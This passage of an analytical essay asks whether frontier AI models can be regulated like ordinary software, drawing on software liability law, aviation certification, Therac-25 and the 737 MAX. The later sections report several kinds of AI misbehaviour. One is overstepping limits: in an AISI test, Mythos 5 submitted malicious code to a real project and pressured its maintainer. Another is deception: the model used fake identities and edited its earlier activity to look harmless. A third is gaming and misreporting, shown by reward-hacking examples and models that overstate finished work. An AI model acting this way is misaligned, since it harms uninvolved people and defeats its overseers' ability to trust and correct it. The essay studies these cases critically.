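According to the third premise, liability helped make software reliable. In the United States, two legal obstacles have together kept that liability weak.

The first is the licence. Software companies usually license a program instead of selling it, and the terms typically disclaim most warranties and limit any compensation to the price paid. American courts have generally enforced such terms, even when the customer could read them only after paying. In *Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000), a building contractor used a program to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. The supplier already knew of the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. The Supreme Court of Washington state still held the contractor to the licence, which limited damages to the fee for the program.

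A customer who gets nothing under the contract might sue for negligence instead, but the economic-loss rule usually prevents someone whose only loss is money from recovering it through a negligence or product liability claim. The US Supreme Court adopted a version of the rule in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about defective ship turbines that had damaged only themselves. One reason for the rule is that a buyer and seller can decide in advance who will bear a commercial loss and set the price accordingly. Another is that a supplier could otherwise owe unlimited sums to strangers, since one failed program can delay thousands of businesses.

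That reasoning works best when the two sides bargain. Most software customers click to accept terms they cannot change, and a passenger stranded by an airline's computer failure has no contract with the company that supplied the software. Since software failures mostly cost money and seldom injure anyone, the rule excludes the typical case. Claims for physical injury can still succeed, although American courts have disagreed about whether software is a "product" to which strict liability applies.

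Neither obstacle is absolute. Delta Air Lines said the CrowdStrike crash cost it more than $500 million, while CrowdStrike said their contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, which the cap may not cover. But suppliers seldom faced such claims during the decades in which the software industry built its reliability record, so advocates can cite that record as a success for testing, competition and repair but can't give lawsuits much of the credit.

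### Europe's change of course

The European Union has decided that this division of costs is wrong, and in 2024 it adopted two laws to change it.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning software and devices that connect to a network or another device. Cars, medical devices and certified aviation equipment are exempt and have their own rules. A manufacturer must assess the security risks, sell the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, keep a list of its main software components and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The list addresses the difficulty organisations had in finding Log4j. Foundations that support open-source software have only light duties, but a company that builds a free component into a product it sells must check that component.

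Before sale, the manufacturer must also carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the product meets the requirements. It may do this itself for most products. Operating systems, browsers and password managers belong to an "important" class, and their makers may do the assessment themselves only if they follow recognised standards. Firewalls and some other security products need an outside assessor even if their makers follow those standards. Fines go up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

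The act came into force on December 10, 2024. Under its timetable as adopted, from September 11, 2026 manufacturers must report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it, even if the product was already on the market. The other main duties apply from December 11, 2027.

The new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. It replaces a 1985 directive that left the status of software unclear, and it expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems and cloud programs. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective or caused the damage when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. A maker can be liable for failing to supply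 a security update, and cannot use licence terms to exclude liability. Free software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Products already on the market stay under the old rules. National law matters because a directive alone does not give one private party a claim against another. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person would have to rely on existing law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

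Even the new directive does not cover most of the economic loss. It entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. A company that loses only money, as Delta says it did, must still rely on its contract and on national law.

### What is left of "unregulated and reliable"

Ordinary software is unregulated only in the sense that it does not need approval before release. It is reliable in everyday uses where a failure does little harm and someone can see it and admit it. It is not reliable when a rare failure hits millions of machines at once, or when a powerful organisation insists that a wrong figure is right. Where the record was good, customers also paid for much of it by absorbing losses from which the licence and the economic-loss rule protected suppliers.

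The EU studied the software market, found its security inadequate and still did not require a public authority to approve most programs before sale. This supports the weaker version of the software argument, which denies only that an authority should be able to block a release. But the EU also decided that fixing problems after release is not enough. It now requires, or soon will, a security assessment before sale, years of patches, quick reports of attacks and compensation for injuries. In Europe at least, treating frontier models like ordinary software would mean applying all of these requirements to them.

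## What certification does where software can kill

Some products that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves to other rules, such as aircraft equipment and the riskiest medical devices, need certification. This is a formal finding by an authority or accredited body that the product meets a standard. Casado accepted that computers aboard aircraft are a special case. They show what engineers and governments do when it is too dangerous to discover faults by letting people use the product.

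### The Therac-25

In medicine, regulators paid little attention to software until it had killed patients. The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold in the 1980s. It could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons or with X-rays, which it made by firing a far stronger beam at a metal target. Without the target, the strong beam could kill. Earlier models had mechanical and electrical safeguards against this. AECL left most of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of it reused from the older machines.

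Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died of their injuries. In two of the accidents, at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the operator had selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. Only part of the program registered the correction. The older Therac-20 had the same fault, but nobody had noticed it because hardware safeguards had prevented any injury.

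Hoare's account of repair in use assumes that each failure does limited harm and that someone can trace it to the program, and neither was true here. After an overdose in Ontario that AECL could not reproduce, the company blamed a switch, changed the design, and announced that safety had improved at least 100,000-fold. Four more patients then received overdoses. AECL first responded to the Tyler accidents by telling hospitals to disable the key that let operators move back up the screen to edit an entry.

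The FDA had allowed the machine onto the market after judging it similar to devices already on sale, and at the time it did not routinely examine the software in such devices. In 1987 it pressed for hospitals to stop using the machine routinely until AECL made permanent repairs, including new hardware safeguards. It then began asking for documentation of the software in risky new devices. A 1990 law required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that devices may have caused.

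### How a flight-control function gets approved

Until the late 1970s, aviation regulators assessed an aircraft's software much as they assessed its mechanical parts, by testing how often it failed. By then programs had become complex enough that design mistakes were a concern, and the first version of the current software standard followed in 1982.

Suppose a manufacturer wants a function that lowers an airliner's nose when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and are about to lose lift. Two sensors, one on each side of the nose, measure the angle.

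The manufacturer begins with the aircraft, before anyone writes code. John Rushby (2015) points out in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that the American rule on aircraft systems is less than a page long and does not mention software. The more harm a failure could do, the rarer it must be, and no single failure may be able to cause a catastrophe. A catastrophic failure, one that could prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely, must be so improbable that nobody expects it to happen during the combined working life of all aircraft of that type. For flight control, Levy and Perl (2026) give the limit in *Bounding the Black Box* as a failure probability of one in a billion per hour, which is far too low for testing alone to confirm.

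Engineers therefore ask what would happen if the function failed to act or acted at the wrong moment. If an unwanted push could drive the aircraft into the ground, the failure is catastrophic and the software belongs to Level A, the strictest of five levels in the DO-178C standard. RTCA, which advises the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), published the standard in 2011, and the FAA accepts it as one way to comply with the rule. The standard sets objectives for what the developer's evidence has to show and mostly leaves the method open. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) gives the number of objectives for Levels A to D.

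| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | How much of the code tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition shown to matter on its own |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

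The manufacturer's safety engineers give the programmers system requirements. The programmers turn these into high-level software requirements, then more detailed ones, and finally code. Reviewers check each layer against the one above. The first of these checks has seven objectives, one of which is that the requirements suit the computer that will run the program. Rushby worked on a Space Shuttle project in which engineers spent many months on requirements before discovering that the Shuttle's old computers could not do the specified calculation in the few milliseconds available.

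Developers must also trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, so that they notice if somebody forgot to write a function. They must trace the code back to a requirement as well, to find any code that nobody asked for.

Engineers write the tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests ran. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. Level A requires the most thorough version, modified condition/decision coverage. *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994) defines it as showing, by running the program, that each condition in a decision independently and correctly affects the outcome.

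In the nose-lowering function, let A mean that the left sensor reads too steep an angle, B that the right sensor does, and C that the aircraft is in the air. The function must push the nose down if (A or B) and C. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough.

| Test | A: left sensor too steep | B: right sensor too steep | C: in the air | Push nose down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
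| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the left sensor, and their outcomes differ, which shows that the left sensor affects the outcome. Tests 2 and 3 do the same for the right sensor, and tests 1 and 4 for being in the air. Level B needs only one test in which the outcome is yes and one in which it is no, so a tester could set all three conditions to yes and then all three to no. A program that ignored the right sensor would pass both of those tests but fail test 3. Showing the effect of each condition in a decision with ten conditions takes at least 11 tests, whereas testing every combination takes 1,024. Even so, Hayhurst and Veerhusen report in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that many developers in an industry survey thought the requirement difficult and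 its cost exorbitant.

The tests cannot reveal the flaw in this function. If the left sensor jams at a steep reading, the program will push the nose down in level flight. Test 1 exercised that behaviour and passed because, under the requirement, a steep reading from either sensor is enough. The rule against single failures should have excluded this design, but engineers apply that rule in the hazard assessment. If they get the assessment wrong, the programmers will write code that correctly implements a flawed requirement.

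Thirty of the Level A objectives require someone other than the person who did the work to check it. Accredited evaluators then examine the project at four stages of development under the authority's oversight, as *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes. In the United States many of these evaluators work for the manufacturer.

The FAA approves software only as part of a specific product, so the same code needs a new approval for use in a different aircraft. When the manufacturer changes the software, it has to work out what the change could affect, repeat the relevant reviews and tests, and get the new version approved before airlines may fly with it.

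### Factories, cars and medical devices

Other industries also demand more evidence where a failure would do more harm, but they differ in how they set the level of evidence required and in who checks it.

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as the one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It has four levels, each with a permitted range of failure rates and a set of recommended techniques. Manufacturers often pay a private body to certify compliance.

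ISO 26262 adapts this approach to cars. Engineers set the level by asking how badly people could be hurt, how often the dangerous situation arises, and whether the driver could still control the car. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, note that ISO 26262 contains its own procedure for assessing hazards, which DO-178C leaves to other documents. In the United States, however, carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety rules, and no authority approves a car before sale.

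IEC 62304, a standard for medical software, puts software that could contribute to death or serious injury in its strictest class, C. It also sets requirements for how manufacturers handle problem reports and changes after release. Even in safety-critical fields, an outside authority does not always decide whether a product may go on sale, and much of the work is developers following a demanding procedure and keeping evidence that they did.

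### Whether certification deserves the credit

Rushby wrote in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious airplane incident to faulty software, although some incidents had come from faulty requirements. Levy and Perl repeat the claim that no recorded commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. Rushby, whose research NASA partly funded through a contract with Boeing, calls current practice "undeniably effective" but adds that "we do not really know why".

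DO-178C does not contain a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Explicate ’78* (2018), Michael Holloway and Patrick Graydon of NASA tried to recover the reasons for the standard's objectives by reconstructing the argument that the objectives imply. They often found no stated reason for an objective. The committee behind the standard had broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but much less on why, and less still on which levels each should apply to.

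The argument they recovered is mainly about correctness. Software is safe enough if its requirements include everything needed for safety and it meets them. DO-178C deals with whether the software meets its requirements, and relies on a separate safety process to get the requirements right.

It is still puzzling that reviews of documents and code can tell anyone how often an aircraft will fail in flight. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini propose that the reviews give engineers confidence that the software has no dangerous faults at all. Let p be the probability that it has none, and q the chance that it fails on any one flight if it does have some. The chance that it survives n flights without a failure is then

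p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The first term stays the same however many flights there are. Suppose p is 99 per cent and q is one in ten million. Over 100 million flights, software with such a fault has about one chance in 22,000 of never failing. But software assessed this way still has a 99 per cent chance of never failing, because it probably has no such fault.

Test flights don't settle the remaining one per cent, because a thousand or so flights are too few to show much about a fleet's whole life. Rushby and colleagues reply that the authority needs confidence only in the first few months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they support confidence in the next few, when the fleet is larger. On this account regulators do learn from use, but they start with strong evidence that the software has no fatal faults. The theory fits what regulators do, though Rushby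 and colleagues had yet to test whether it holds with realistic numbers.

There is little direct evidence on individual parts of the standard. In *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003), Andy German reported on analyses of British military avionics, in which specialists and software tools examined the code without running it. They found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between Level A and Level B, although Level A requires more thorough tests. About one per cent of the anomalies affected safety. This suggests that the extra testing did little to remove the kind of fault these analyses find, but the comparison may be unfair. Dewi Daniels, who helped analyse the software of the C-130J transport aircraft, called the analysis flawed in a mailing-list discussion, *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019), because his team had to examine the code before anyone had tested it.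 Another engineer asked whether all the code German compared had been analysed before testing. If it had, the result is almost no evidence about the value of testing.

Graydon and Holloway doubt the argument from the good record for broader reasons. Nobody has measured how closely compliance and safety go together, and doing so would be hard because accidents are so rare. At least three other factors might also produce both compliance and safety.

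- Conservative design. Aircraft have duplicate systems and backups, and crews can sometimes take over when automation goes wrong.
- Experienced firms. Few companies build airliners. Several experts at a workshop that Graydon and Holloway organised thought the best teams would go on building safe software if someone took the standards away.
- Accident investigation. The United States has investigated air accidents systematically since 1926, and manufacturers and regulators have changed designs and rules in response.

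These explanations mostly overlap with certification. The rule against single failures forces manufacturers to duplicate systems, the cost of compliance keeps inexperienced firms out, and investigators' findings end up in the standards. Graydon and Holloway also suggest that a standard might work mainly by giving assessors leverage, since developers who fear being refused approval have a reason to adopt better practices.

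Older industries also offer before-and-after comparisons, though it is just as hard to tell what caused the improvement. Britain had 561 boiler explosions from 1866 to 1875 and 317 from 1886 to 1895, and deaths fell from 636 to 185, even though boilers were running at higher pressures. Laws on boilers had brought inspections and investigations, but contemporaries credited better design, operation and technology. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to write safety cases, and within a decade reportable accidents had fallen by more than 75 per cent. The evidence is good enough to credit the whole system of rules, inspection and investigation with some of the improvement, but it does not show how much is due to the software standard, let alone to any one of its 71 objectives.

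### Correct software, wrong requirements

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how software can meet its requirements and still cause a crash. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. It used one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

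The software did what its requirements specified, but Boeing had misjudged the hazard. It rated an unwanted push in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. That rating allowed the design to depend on one sensor. During development Boeing also roughly quadrupled the largest single movement of the tail. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with the other alarms a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

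The FAA could have refused approval but did not, and the people who held that power did not understand what they were approving. The agency had delegated much of the assessment to Boeing's own staff, and its specialists received information about MCAS in fragments. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

Regulators then relied on fixing the software after release, which also failed. After the first crash, the FAA reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. The second crash came three months later. Authorities around the world grounded the aircraft, and the FAA took 20 months to approve its return. The new software compares both sensors, pushes only once each time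 the angle gets too steep, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counteract. CrowdStrike had sent out its corrected file in 78 minutes, but a faulty correction to the aircraft's software could have killed everyone aboard.

Levy and Perl published their claim about DO-178 seven years after the second crash. The claim can still be literally true, because MCAS followed its requirements. A record of crashes caused by software failures therefore measures only the part of safety that DO-178C covers.

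Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, thinks cases like this are typical. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she argues that most losses involving software result from errors in the requirements. Traditional safety engineering looks for a part that breaks and adds a spare, but an accident can also happen when every part works as designed and the combination is unsafe.

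One of her examples is an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. Its software prevented pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, which is a sensible precaution. But the aircraft was skidding on a film of water on the runway, so the sensors did not register a landing. The software blocked reverse thrust when the pilots needed it to stop the aircraft, which ran off the end of the runway.

Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A pilot or a program chooses actions based on a picture of the aircraft's state, and accidents happen when that picture is wrong. At Warsaw the pilots knew they had landed, but the program's data indicated that they had not. Engineers using her method, STPA, look for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances, then ask what could lead a person or a program to give them. They can do this before a detailed design exists. Leveson thinks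 this matters because once a design is finished, there is pressure to show that it is safe. She cites the inquiry into the 2006 crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, in Afghanistan, which found that the safety work had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for dangers.

Her diagnosis has wide support. Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C may produce a correct implementation of bad requirements, and Rushby makes a similar distinction. The evidence for her remedy, STPA, is less settled. She describes one comparison in which an experienced team using HAZOP, an older method common in the chemical industry, produced 436 recommendations for a fertiliser plant but missed a valve problem that contributed to a hydrogen fire. Her slides, *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, refer to hundreds of evaluations of STPA, all favourable. But she invented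 STPA, and her 2026 paper says there have been very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP. Existing rules also addressed Boeing's problem, since they required a hazard assessment, and a better one would have treated MCAS as far more dangerous.

### How far the example reaches

Where a single failure could kill many people, governments and manufacturers demanded evidence before release rather than leaving customers to find the faults. In aviation, an authority had to accept that evidence. This is a principled exception to the argument from ordinary software, because it applies where Hoare's assumption of limited harm fails.

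The exception is also narrow. Certifiers judge a specific function in a specific setting, such as nose control in one type of airliner. On the same aircraft, the passengers' entertainment system usually falls under Level E, which has no objectives to meet. German estimated that only about a tenth of a military aircraft's software was safety-critical. Software on the ground almost never goes through anything like DO-178C, and it would be far more expensive if it did.

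This procedure is hard to apply to the release of a frontier model. Certification starts with identifying the worst result that the failure of a particular function could cause, but developers release a general-purpose model before anyone has decided which functions it will perform.

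## How a trained model fails, compared with a program

The records for Level A flight software link every requirement to the code that meets it, so investigators can follow the links backwards if the software malfunctions. Most ordinary programs have no such records, but engineers can usually still trace a failure to its cause.

After CrowdStrike's crash, engineers could load the bad rule file into the same program, get the same crash and see which instruction had tried to read the missing value. From that, they could also tell which other rules would crash the program, including ones nobody had seen yet. CrowdStrike found the flaw within hours, as the software engineering researcher Mary Shaw notes in *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026).

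Suppose an insurer's chatbot tells a customer that a policy covers flood damage when it does not. The chatbot runs on a language model, which produces text one fragment at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and a program picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same question may get a correct answer the next time. An engineer who has the model's weights can switch off the randomness, reproduce the wrong answer and record every multiplication and addition that led to it. There will be billions, all arithmetically correct. The program that does the arithmetic is working as its programmers intended, and none of its code deals with floods.

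The error comes from the weights, which come from training. Developers first train a model to predict a huge collection of text. They then have it attempt tasks, give each attempt a score, called a reward, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The error may have arisen because most of the policies in the training text covered floods, or because the scoring favoured confident answers. To test either explanation properly, the developer would have to retrain the model without the suspected cause, which is usually far too expensive for a frontier model.

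An engineer may still be able to trace part of a failure. Many company chatbots search the company's documents and pass the results to the model. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend testing the search and the writing separately, because a wrong answer can come from either. If the search fetched last year's policy, the engineer can fix that as an ordinary fault, but if it fetched the right policy and the model contradicted it, the engineer can trace the error no further than the model.

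### How far interpretability closes the gap

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a trained model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced a wrong answer much as an engineer would trace a bug. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku had named a famous paper that he did not write.

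The researchers approximated the model's internal workings with "features", patterns of activity that people can often label, and mapped which features influenced which others. By default, the model declines to answer questions about people. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this default. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress it, but the model did not have the fact it needed, so it produced a plausible guess. When the researchers strengthened or weakened such features for other names, they changed whether the model answered, which is good evidence that the mechanism is real.

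This explanation, like CrowdStrike's, predicts further errors, in this case about well-known people whose work the model has learned little about. But the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. And although it shows how the weights produced an answer, it doesn't show why training produced those weights.

A year later, investigators of a much more serious failure still relied mainly on what the model wrote. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the model's answers to questions and its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before acting. They warn that it is unclear how to verify either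 kind of evidence, but say the notes were crucial to understanding the incident. Interpretability has therefore made some short, simple outputs easier to trace, but it has not yet made a model's failures as traceable as a program's.

### Whether a model is software

Differences like these led the risk researcher David Manheim to argue in 2024 that AI is not software. He describes software as understandable instructions that people write to make a computer do what they want, and its failures follow from those instructions. A model, by contrast, is a set of numbers that nobody chose. Software creates and runs the model, but software also takes and stores digital photos, and people don't look for a bug in the code when a photographer takes a bad picture.

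Critics replied that this definition was too narrow. Running a model means running code from start to finish. Most software mixes code with data, and people do not necessarily write either. Video games include artwork, and a programmer could write a model's weights into a program as fixed constants. Ordinary software can also be unpredictable, because some programs use random numbers and some bugs appear only with a particular combination of input, data and hardware. One critic worried that people who stop thinking of AI as software will drift into philosophy and neglect problems they could fix.

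The critics are right about the word, and CrowdStrike's crash supports them, because the company had changed only a data file. Shaw uses the case to argue that data matters as much as code and that developers check it less often. But Manheim's practical point still holds, because CrowdStrike's engineers knew what each of the 21 fields in their file was for, and nobody has a comparable description of a model's weights.

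Whatever we call a model, four properties affect whether the record of ordinary software is a guide to it: whether someone can find the cause of a wrong output, whether a specification defines which outputs are wrong, whether a correction changes only what it should, and whether the system chooses its own steps towards a goal. Ordinary programs vary a good deal in how easy they are to trace, specify and correct, but very few choose their own steps in the open world.

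### What large programs have in common with models

No one understands all of a program with tens of millions of lines. Shaw points out that the reasons for its design are often known only to the people who built it, and are lost when those people leave. In several papers at a 2026 conference, researchers tried to use AI to recover the design of programs from their code. They mostly succeeded in finding the parts and the connections between them, but not the ideas that had led programmers to divide the work that way.

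Large programs also interact in ways nobody planned. In 1995 a team that had tried to build a system from reusable components reported that the components expected different message formats, and that several were each built to control the program's main loop. The components' developers had documented them in good faith but had not known that these details would conflict. In a more recent case, an engineer changed the data that a component in a chip factory collected for its own use, and other teams complained because their programs depended on that data. Even fixing a bug could cause trouble if another program had been adjusting for the error.

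Most programs are only partly specified. Customers leave out expectations that seem too obvious to mention, and programmers work until the result is good enough. Shaw thinks this is usually sensible, because handling a failure often costs less than preventing it.

These similarities mean that incomplete understanding alone can't justify reviewing models, since the same argument would require review of operating systems. But a model's failures are harder to explain than a program's. Programmers divide a program into parts that they can read and test one at a time, so they can usually explain a particular failure given enough time and money. An investigator may spend both on a model's failure and still have no explanation. Shaw stresses how imprecise ordinary software engineering is, but still regards the statistical basis of language models as different in kind from the uncertainty that engineers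 are used to, such as variation in a machine's physical parts or in its input.

### Wrong answers that look right

A program's crash is hard to miss, but a model that has no good answer will often give a bad one in the same fluent prose as a good one. Badagi and colleagues, at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describe companies' AI systems as failing through wrong answers that look just like right ones and that ordinary monitoring records as successful responses. An agent, meaning a model that takes actions with software tools, can also reach the right answer by a faulty method. A test that checks only the answer will pass it, even though the same method may fail on the next task.

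Ordinary programs can also produce plausible wrong figures, as the Horizon accounting system did for years. But an accountant can add up the entries in a ledger and show that the total is wrong. Many of the tasks people give to models, such as summarising a long file or drafting advice, can only be checked by doing the work again. Hoare's account of repair in use depends on someone noticing the failures, so it applies less well to these tasks.

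How much these failures matter depends on whether someone is checking for them. Shaw sorts programs by how much harm a failure would do and by how likely a person is to notice a problem and step in. She warns that successful products take on new responsibilities over time, and that people should demand greater confidence in them as they do. An employee who reads each letter a model drafts will catch many of its errors. If the company then lets the model send the letters itself, the arrangement becomes more dangerous even though the model's weights are the same.

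### Rewards met in the wrong way

The software in Boeing's 737 MAX met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. Training can fail in a similar way. Developers reward something that usually goes with what they want, and get a model that earns the reward without doing what they wanted. Researchers call this reward misspecification.

In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a model they had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The model steered its boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats, and it never finished the race, but the model scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

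The same thing can happen with useful work. Suppose developers give a coding model one point whenever a program passes all its tests. Repairing the program properly earns the point on 30 per cent of attempts, and rewriting the tests earns it on 95 per cent. Once the model has tried this cheat, training will make it more common. Developers can take points away for rewriting tests, but only if they think of the cheat and can detect it.

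A missed requirement and a misspecified reward both begin with people writing down the wrong goal. But Boeing's engineers also wrote down what MCAS would do, so a reviewer who understood the hazard could have objected before the aircraft flew. Nobody wrote an instruction to circle the lagoon, so a reviewer had none to object to. Training also searches for whatever scores well, so it tends to find the gaps in a reward, but a programmer who noticed that a requirement made no sense would probably ask about it.

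A model no longer receives rewards once it is in use, but it may keep the behaviour they encouraged. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This would be expected if training had rewarded work that looked finished, but the account is one researcher's experience and does not establish the cause.

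### Systems that choose means to an end

A fault in an ordinary program does nothing until some input triggers it, and if a firewall blocks the result, the program does not try another route. Some ordinary programs choose between options, as a chess program does with moves, but their programmers defined those options. An agent with internet access can do things that nobody listed in advance.

Anthropic describes an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a human maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed. The rejection would have stopped an ordinary program, but the agent treated it as an obstacle to remove.

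AISI's incident is better documented. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. It tested seven models in 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report*. The agents had access to the open internet, which they needed to download tools. AISI had also switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the most the models could do. The public cannot get the models in this form.

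In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages designed to get real people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

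The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI discovered the attack on July 28, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network, and ended all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

AISI accepts that its own choices helped cause this. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the agent could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it did not think models with safety training needed to be told. But some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

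Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic did not attribute all of this behaviour to the test conditions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that the assessment also found severe overreach.

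### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", so perhaps it had mistaken a real maintainer for part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation by replaying the attack in a simulation with no internet connection.

On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue the task and, separately, asked it whether an attack would harm anyone and whether the task allowed one.

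With about four pieces of added evidence, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16 pieces, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. A model might give more weight to an order in the user's instructions than to one in a summary, but mistaken identity cannot be the whole explanation.

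Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, but human programmers who use the assistant keep such files too. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid reason, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that would let the attack continue. If the mistakes had been random, some should have favoured the opposite conclusion.

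Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that favours completing tasks. They also suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They lacked the information about training needed to test either idea. Unlike CrowdStrike's explanation of its crash, theirs describes only a tendency and a probable cause, and does not identify which other situations will bring the tendency out.

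The researchers then built 100 simulated security challenges to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The other four models did so in 1 per cent or fewer. The newer Anthropic models tried this much less often than Mythos 5, but they also recognised more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs it wrote in its notes that the results of its actions were fabricated.

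When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, the reasons in their notes were mostly practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. The reasons in the other models' notes were mostly harm or the limits of the task. A model that stops only because of obstacles may attack more often as it becomes more capable, whereas a bug in a payroll program does not become more dangerous because the program gets better at payroll.

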